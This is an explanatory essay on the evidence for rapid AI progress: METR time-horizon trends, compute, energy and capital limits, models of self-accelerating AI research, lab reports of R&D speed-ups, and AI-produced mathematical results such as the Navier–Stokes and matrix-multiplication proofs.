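The leading models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks. Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

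The growth rate is more reliable than the level. METR's previous task set had only about 230 tasks, few of them long enough to challenge the best models. In a March note, METR (2026) called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for one model was 5 to 66 hours.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the recorded times humans took on the tasks. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The check kept the same tasks, however, and when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. At either rate, time horizons grow at least fourfold a year.

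A model with a time horizon of 27 hours is expected to succeed about half the time on 27-hour tasks overall, but it may always succeed at some and always fail at others. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length. The model always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used to measure task length also come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows a company's code might finish the same task much faster, so METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer.

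### Why fast improvement is not enough

These trends are steep, but that doesn't refute the view, because each is a trend in only one input. Desktop computers became about 100 million times more powerful over half a century while economic growth stayed near 2%. When tasks are weak links, the limit on output depends on how much of the economy machines have taken over, and making the machines faster doesn't raise that limit.

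Even free software would make the US only about 2% richer at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and software that is ten times cheaper to produce would already make it 1.8% richer. If chips doubled in power every nine months instead of every two years, the US would reach the 2% gain sooner, but the gain would not grow any larger.

The reply therefore also needs to claim either that the gains from AI now spread across most tasks or that they feed back into AI research and speed up progress. If the gains spread, machines could take over far more than the historical 2% of remaining human tasks each year, even without feedback in research.

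### Do the gains spread across most tasks?

METR's comparisons across fields offer some support. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If models' time horizon in a field is a hundredth of their horizon in software, they are between six and seven doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach today's software level in about two years. This is the best argument that AI's unevenness is temporary, but it assumes that every field improves as fast as software. METR's comparisons also rely largely on benchmarks, so they leave out work that nobody has found a way to score.

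Models do worse when success is hard to check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but less well for choosing a research direction, which may take a year to prove right or wrong.

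Ordinary office work is hard to check too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is a small research organisation with demanding work, so a model that failed there might still do well in an insurance office. But the six included the two models that score highest on Epoch's general index of AI capability, so a high score does not guarantee competence at a particular job.

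AI performance is uneven even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This is all digital work in AI research, the field the company knows best, so the differences across the whole economy are probably larger.

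In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's method are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap comes from differences in measurement, because an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, but that would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam adds that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters expected.

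Yet OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress on longer tasks. In March its agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of those and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If success falls by another 11 points when the length doubles again, they could complete about 24% of tasks that would take eight to sixteen hours. The length of tasks that agents complete about a quarter of the time would then have quadrupled in seven months, almost exactly the pace METR measured.

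Naam and METR could therefore both be right. Agents are quickly getting better at ambitious work while still failing too often at short jobs. In mathematics or drug design, where one success in four attempts can be very valuable, progress on ambitious work matters more. A company that wants to hand its payroll over to agents needs reliability, which has improved more slowly.

All of this evidence concerns work on a computer. In Jones and Tonetti's model, unlimited work of this kind would raise US output by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. Spread over five years, that gain would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, which would refute the trend version of the view but be far from explosive. For the gains to reach most tasks, AI also has to spread to physical work.

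### Limits to continued growth

Defenders of the view can also reply that the trends will slow. The largest training runs have used about five times more computation each year since 2020, according to Epoch, while the capacity of new chips has lately grown only 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips doubles every year. A run that used 1% of them today would need all of them in less than seven years, so growth in training computation has to slow before then unless chip production grows faster.

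Electricity is another limit. An Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. It has a power capacity of roughly 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. If that draw is now 30 gigawatts and doubles every year, in four years it would equal the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips would help, but companies would still need to build power stations and grid connections at an extraordinary pace.

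Chip supply is slow to expand for similar reasons. A new chip factory takes years to build and equip, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) contrast this with software, where a company can use an improvement almost immediately.

Money may run short first. In June Epoch projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing that spending, they would then have to draw on savings, borrow, sell shares or earn much more from AI. If the industry spent $500 billion this year and raised that by 77% annually, it would be spending more than $8 trillion in 2031, or several percent of world output. Investors would fund that only if AI had already become enormously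 profitable, which would count against the "nothing ever happens" view.

Data are a less certain limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have got around this limit by having models generate their own practice material and check the results. In fields such as biology, where checking may require a slow and expensive experiment, a shortage of data could last much longer. This would slow the spread of AI to new kinds of work more than it would slow progress in software.

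None of these limits implies that progress will stop suddenly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 3,300 hours by the end of 2028, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Even if the doubling time lengthens to 7.2 months, they will reach about 300 hours, or nearly two months of work. A defender who relies on limits to scaling must therefore argue that they will take effect very soon, or that long software projects matter little to the rest of the economy.

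## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

The "nothing ever happens" view could turn out to be wrong if AI speeds up AI research, even if AI spreads slowly to the rest of the economy. The best reply is that research gets harder as it advances, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If each improvement takes more work than the last, automating that work may only keep progress at its old pace.

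### Eighteen times the effort

Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, is the standard example of research getting harder. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists found that the industry put about 18 times as much research into chips in 2014 as in 1971 and got roughly the same rate of improvement. Research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort, had halved about every ten years.

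The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will become many times more intelligent than any person within years or months. Thorstad thinks this claim needs very strong evidence and that its two main defences don't provide it. Harris's *Summary* condenses the paper for general readers.

One defence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months. If that were true, smarter designers should make the doublings come faster. But the effort wasn't constant, because the industry kept adding researchers to maintain the pace. The other defence is David Chalmers's claim that more intelligent designers always make at least proportionately better designs. Chalmers cites Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over the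 average person in design ability led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is evidence about only one level of design ability, while an explosion needs the proportion to hold at every step.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. Leading chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but performance at chess, Go and weather forecasting has risen by a fixed amount each time computing power multiplied by a given factor. This argument is weaker, because how fast performance appears to grow depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises steadily.

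Thorstad is right about Bostrom's mistake, but the chip figures don't rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times while the transistor count doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If the research workforce had doubled whenever the transistor count did, it would have grown much faster than the work got harder, and progress would have sped up. An AI workforce could grow this way, unlike a human one, because twice the computing power can run twice as many copies. Research does get harder, but whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder it gets compared with how fast the workforce grows.

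### How strong the feedback has to be

Jones published a model in 1995 that makes this comparison exact. In a simple form, it is:

*flow of improvements = constant × research effort × technology^φ*

The exponent φ (phi) is the percentage by which the flow of improvements rises when technology gets 1% better. It combines two effects. Existing knowledge helps researchers find more improvements, but it also means they have already found the easy ones.

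Suppose a technology stands at 100 and gains 10 a year, which is 10% growth. When it reaches 200, it has to gain 20 a year to keep growing by 10%, and more than 20 for growth to speed up. With the number of researchers and the supply of chips held fixed, growth therefore accelerates only if a 1% improvement in the technology raises the yearly gain by more than 1%. Phi is the percentage by which a 1% improvement raises the yearly gain, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, it is well below one in older industries from farming to semiconductors.

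AI adds another feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more of the research on algorithms. To find the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply its links. If 1% better algorithms make AI 1% more capable, and that raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.5. They then add phi, the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. In the table below, the only difference between the two columns is a somewhat stronger loop through AI:

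| | Progress fades | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of existing algorithms | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loop through more capable AI | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Time for the first doubling of efficiency | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time for the fifth | 16 months | 9 months |
| Time for the tenth | 22 months | 6 months |

Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 14 years in the left column and seven and a half in the right. If the sum stayed at 1.1, any number of later doublings would fit into another seven and a half years.

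But the sum probably wouldn't stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at until there is little left to improve in them. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. The steps that AI can't improve also limit the total gain (Amdahl's law).

Fast progress is also poor evidence that the sum has passed one. Burtsev points out that a company can improve its models quickly just by spending more, while a loop with a sum just above one looks like ordinary progress for some time. In his model, companies can also pass one jointly. Suppose two laboratories each return 0.7 of any gain to their own later research and pass 0.4 to the other, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because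 the combined figure is 1.1.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used public data in September 2026 to estimate where AI research stands. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and their calculation amounts to this:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, and so have the staff and computing power that go into research. A doubling of research effort has therefore bought about one doubling of efficiency.
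2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again. That takes roughly 15% more research per point.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point.

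At 9% a point, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about half, so the feedback weakens with each round. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own estimates. If the true gain was twofold, the increase would be 4% a point instead of 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but could become so in the near future.

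Their threshold is less certain than their verdict suggests. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, but they also list estimates of tenfold and 2.5-fold. The tenfold estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the same 9% exceeds, while the 2.5-fold estimate raises it to 18%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster but efficiency is not improving any faster, each doubling of effort improves efficiency less than they estimated, and the threshold is higher.

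The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI earns, which companies can spend on more chips. Including this money would make acceleration more likely, but it would happen more slowly because companies have to sell products and build data centres first.

### Why cheaper AI may matter more than smarter AI

In October 2026 Tadepalli divided the feedback into two parts. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given supply of chips can do on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers they can run doesn't grow.

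Tadepalli measures each part by its returns, meaning the number of times it doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Returns above one sustain an acceleration. Each year, efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold and the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52, so the data fit both an acceleration that quickly fades and a strong one.

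Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from time horizons, using the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed with skilled people. He assumes real research work has a similar mix of short and long tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains. After removing the part of this progress that came from bigger training runs, he gets capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

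He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six uncertain inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both parts strong enough, so an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability strong enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency strong enough | 7% |
| Neither strong enough | 7% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fastest fifth produced one. The 49% figure is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, given inputs Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

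Tadepalli's capability returns may be too high. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, his assumption implies that AI takes over about 92% of the remaining research work each year. But Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At that pace, AI would take over about half of the remaining work in a year, and Tadepalli's formula would give capability returns of just under one. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts work it has handed over to AI, while Tadepalli counts work AI could do. Still, it suggests capability could be the limit more often than in his simulations.

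His model also counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments. Correcting this would strengthen the sceptics' case. However, the model also treats an AI that is better than any person at choosing what to research as merely a more efficient version of a human researcher, and correcting that would weaken their case.

### Chips for experiments

An AI company that suddenly had a million extra researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

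Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade. If companies can easily replace researchers with computing, they should have bought much more computing per employee, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 in their main model, which means that thinking and computing replace each other easily. In that case, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

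But AI models also grew, so an experiment on a model near the size of the largest ones required more computing power each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore use their other economic model to count how many such experiments a company could run with its computing power. They estimate an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so an explosion on a fixed supply of chips would be possible only if each idea made the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

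The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff numbers include salespeople and managers. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used to train models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much computing as its final training runs.

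Whether AI research can accelerate itself depends heavily on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small tests, and AI might find better ways to do so. If it did, researchers could run many more useful experiments on the same chips. But many algorithmic gains show up only in very large runs, which suggests that small tests will miss some of the most valuable ideas.

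Training time could also limit the loop. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, the loop could repeat only about four times a year, however many AI researchers were working on it. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving a finished model with further training.

Chan and colleagues, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, expect a stronger loop once AI does all the research. They cite estimates of returns between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI. If returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Those are big assumptions, because an acceleration of that size would make any remaining shortage of chips, data or time matter much more. Estimates from other fields are also lower. Tadepalli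 lists a study of computer chess that estimates returns at 0.83.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have better data than these economists but have published only part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes several tests of Claude's research skill.

In one test, Claude has to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the program about three times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result, so this is the kind of work where AI does best.

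Choosing what to do next is closer to the part of research that people still lead. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, and asked various models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged the suggestions. The best model beat the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows that newer models are better at this task than older ones, but not that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, since Anthropic chose only moments when people had erred.

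Claude has also run a whole project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it, for about $18,000 in computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer well to full-size models.

None of this measures how much faster research as a whole is going. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, the rise still implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, though some of his colleagues disagree. Staff estimates aren't a reliable substitute. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated on average that AI doubled the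 value of their work in March 2026, up from a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. They found that Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about two years of progress in one. They were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and they tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

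The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details could help competitors go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment.

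Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of the newest internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. If both the polls and METR's estimate were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals would have produced only a twofold gain for the company. Weak links could explain the difference, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still waits for experiments to finish. Exaggeration could also explain it, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

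The polls would matter a great deal if they were accurate. By Cunningham and colleagues' test, acceleration sustains itself if productivity doubles from one model to the next and the newer model scores less than about five points higher. But that test concerns total research effort, and people's work is only part of it.

METR's finding doesn't establish self-sustaining acceleration either, because Anthropic kept adding staff and chips throughout the year, and the test is what would happen if it stopped. But the finding is evidence that AI contributes more than marginally to AI research. A company whose progress has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of its own product, has a feedback loop, even if the loop is still too weak to run without extra chips and people.

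### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

AI researchers were divided on the question before most of this evidence existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

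Company researchers see internal systems that academics don't, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress, so the split doesn't show which group is right. The sample also isn't representative, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and those who had thought most about the subject were presumably more likely to accept.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updated its forecast in November 2026. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

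This continued a trend in the group's forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. He now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

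Mother Jones also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Someone could reach that conclusion with a simple calculation. Anthropic made as much progress in one year as would have taken two at the old pace. If the pace doubles again after every step of that size, the next step takes six months and the one after that takes three, so infinitely many steps fit within a year, as in the explosive version of Good's argument.

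The weak point is the assumption that each doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. If each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last, because research is getting harder, the pace doubles once a year instead. Progress would still become extremely fast, but never infinitely fast. If the speed-up came from a single change, such as the arrival of good coding agents, the pace might not double again. One observed acceleration, with most of the evidence redacted, isn't enough to tell which of these cases is right.

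In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who takes the danger seriously, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks forecasters are reacting too strongly to one report, after paying too little attention to what the companies had said for months. That seems right. The report is good evidence that AI research has sped up, but full automation in 2027 would also require AI to take over, within about a year, the work that people still lead. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

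The defenders' record is no better, though. In August 2025 METR asked forecasters for the probability that growth in effective computation, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. A near-doubling at one company within about a year doesn't meet that condition, but it makes 8% look too low.

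### An acceleration that stays in the laboratory

AI research could accelerate without making AI much better at anything else. To speed up their own development, AI systems need only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. The wider economy depends on broad capabilities, such as managing a building site or working out why a patient isn't recovering. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency improves these broad capabilities less than the last, AI systems could keep getting better at designing AI while becoming hardly more useful to a hospital.

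Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration in the near term is more likely to be narrow. They expect it mainly in work that a computer can check, so mathematics and programming would probably speed up along with AI research.

AI has shown little sign of a broad effect so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Executives may be poor forecasters of such a fast-changing technology, but their plans affect how quickly their companies adopt it.

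A narrow acceleration might also be hard to fund. If AI research needs ever more chips, companies have to earn or borrow the money for them, and a model that excels mainly at improving models has few customers. Local opposition can also block new data centres, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. These limits matter much less if the loop can run on chips that companies already own, as in Tadepalli's model.

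Even a general superintelligence might not transform the economy immediately. Chan and colleagues, who are more worried about an explosion than most economists, accept that such a system would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. That delay would support only the part of the "nothing ever happens" view that concerns growth. The risks of an intelligence explosion, such as an AI that its makers can't control, don't depend on its effect on GDP.

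How long an acceleration would stay narrow is also uncertain. Today's models lag in work that is slow or expensive to check, mainly because they need vast amounts of practice to learn a skill. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system searching for better algorithms might find one that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while it works. Such an AI could learn a trade on the job, and a shortage of training data would no longer hold back automation on building sites or in hospitals.

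## The reply from new methods of science

Even if AI never sped up its own development, it could raise growth by speeding up discovery in other sciences. People who expect this think looms and tractors are the wrong comparison. A better loom makes more cloth, but a better microscope let people see bacteria, and what they learned led to antiseptics and safe drinking water. If AI is more like the microscope, the record of past automation is a poor guide to its effects.

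### A method of invention

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, distinguish robotics, which mostly automates existing work, from deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. They think deep learning could become a general-purpose "method of invention". One of their examples is the lens, which helped people see when used in spectacles, but also let them study entirely new subjects when used in microscopes and telescopes.

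The phrase is older than AI. In 1925 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the 19th century, thinking largely of how German technical schools and companies had turned research into organised work. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches used a version of the phrase for hybrid corn. Hybrid corn was a breeding procedure rather than a single new seed, and breeders in each region could repeat it to get a variety suited to the local soil and weather.

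These precedents support the reply less than they seem to. Thomas Edison opened his research laboratory at Menlo Park in 1876, and large companies later set up their own, but US growth stayed near 2% a year. Experimental science is a better precedent, because growth sped up after it spread through Europe in the 17th century. But the speedup came more than a hundred years later, and historians still disagree about how much of the industrial revolution was due to science.

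But a microscope needs a person to use it, and Edison had to hire people. If AI can also do the thinking, the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people. This is easiest to test in mathematics, because the work needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December 2026 by djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The annualized pace is 16 times that record and at least 70 times the average for those 34 years.

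Mentions measure a problem's fame, not its difficulty or importance. AI companies have good reason to try famous problems first, so the count probably exaggerates how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. Still, ranking by mentions leaves little room to select problems because AI happened to solve them. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim) made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the count doesn't support the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

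Solutions to open mathematical problems suddenly began to appear much faster. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because people found old solutions that had been overlooked. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 372 problems in a single release. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had tried about 4,000, and each solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by its public models.

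The model failed on more than 90% of the problems, and OpenAI hasn't said which ones. But a person who solved 9% of a list of long-standing open problems would be the most productive mathematician in history.

The pace on djbinder's list can't last long, because at 64 problems a year the remaining 68 would be gone in about 13 months. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a comment that Willison (2026) reprints, worries that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". People can pose new problems, but finding a fruitful one often takes years of work.

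### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so such a "blow-up" would mean the equations had stopped describing a real fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

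OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its AI agents found one:

1. On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. It asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). After about 50 hours they found a blow-up.
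3. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler result.
4. The researchers used an AI coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
5. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a proof. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

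The proof constructs a whirlpool that spirals inward and stretches out, spinning faster as it narrows. A proof that pushed the fluid with an infinite force would not count, so the force has to stay smooth while the fluid's speed grows without limit. The agents had to make several enormous quantities in the equations cancel almost exactly.

OpenAI executives told reporters that this cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the text the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public prices of a weaker model. About $6.5 million of that is for Navier–Stokes, which is a lot for a proof but much less than a large physics experiment costs.

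OpenAI says that people chose the problem, moved the agents and passed ideas around, while the agents supplied the mathematics. That account is disputed. OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that proof, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. In November, Tao reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had since gone further, with a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes fluids can blow up with no outside force. AI did much of the work on both sides, whoever deserves the credit.

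### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, especially when they run AI models. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut that lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

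The exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that methods can get arbitrarily close to this exponent, and in November it proved that none can beat it. For grids with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes a trillion steps. An exponent of 2.25 reduces that to a billion, and an exponent of 2 would have reduced it to 100 million.

To prove that no method can do better, the model had to rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines how it did this, starting from a task that seems to have nothing to do with matrices:

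1. A network of simple operations can check a list for duplicates by sorting it and comparing neighbours.
2. Suppose that matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4. The savings would make it possible to compress many of these networks into one.
3. The compressed network would be smaller than the proven minimum for checking that many lists.
4. That is impossible, so the exponent can't be below 9/4.

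Scott Aaronson, a leading researcher on the limits of computation, was more surprised by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2 than by the number 2.25.

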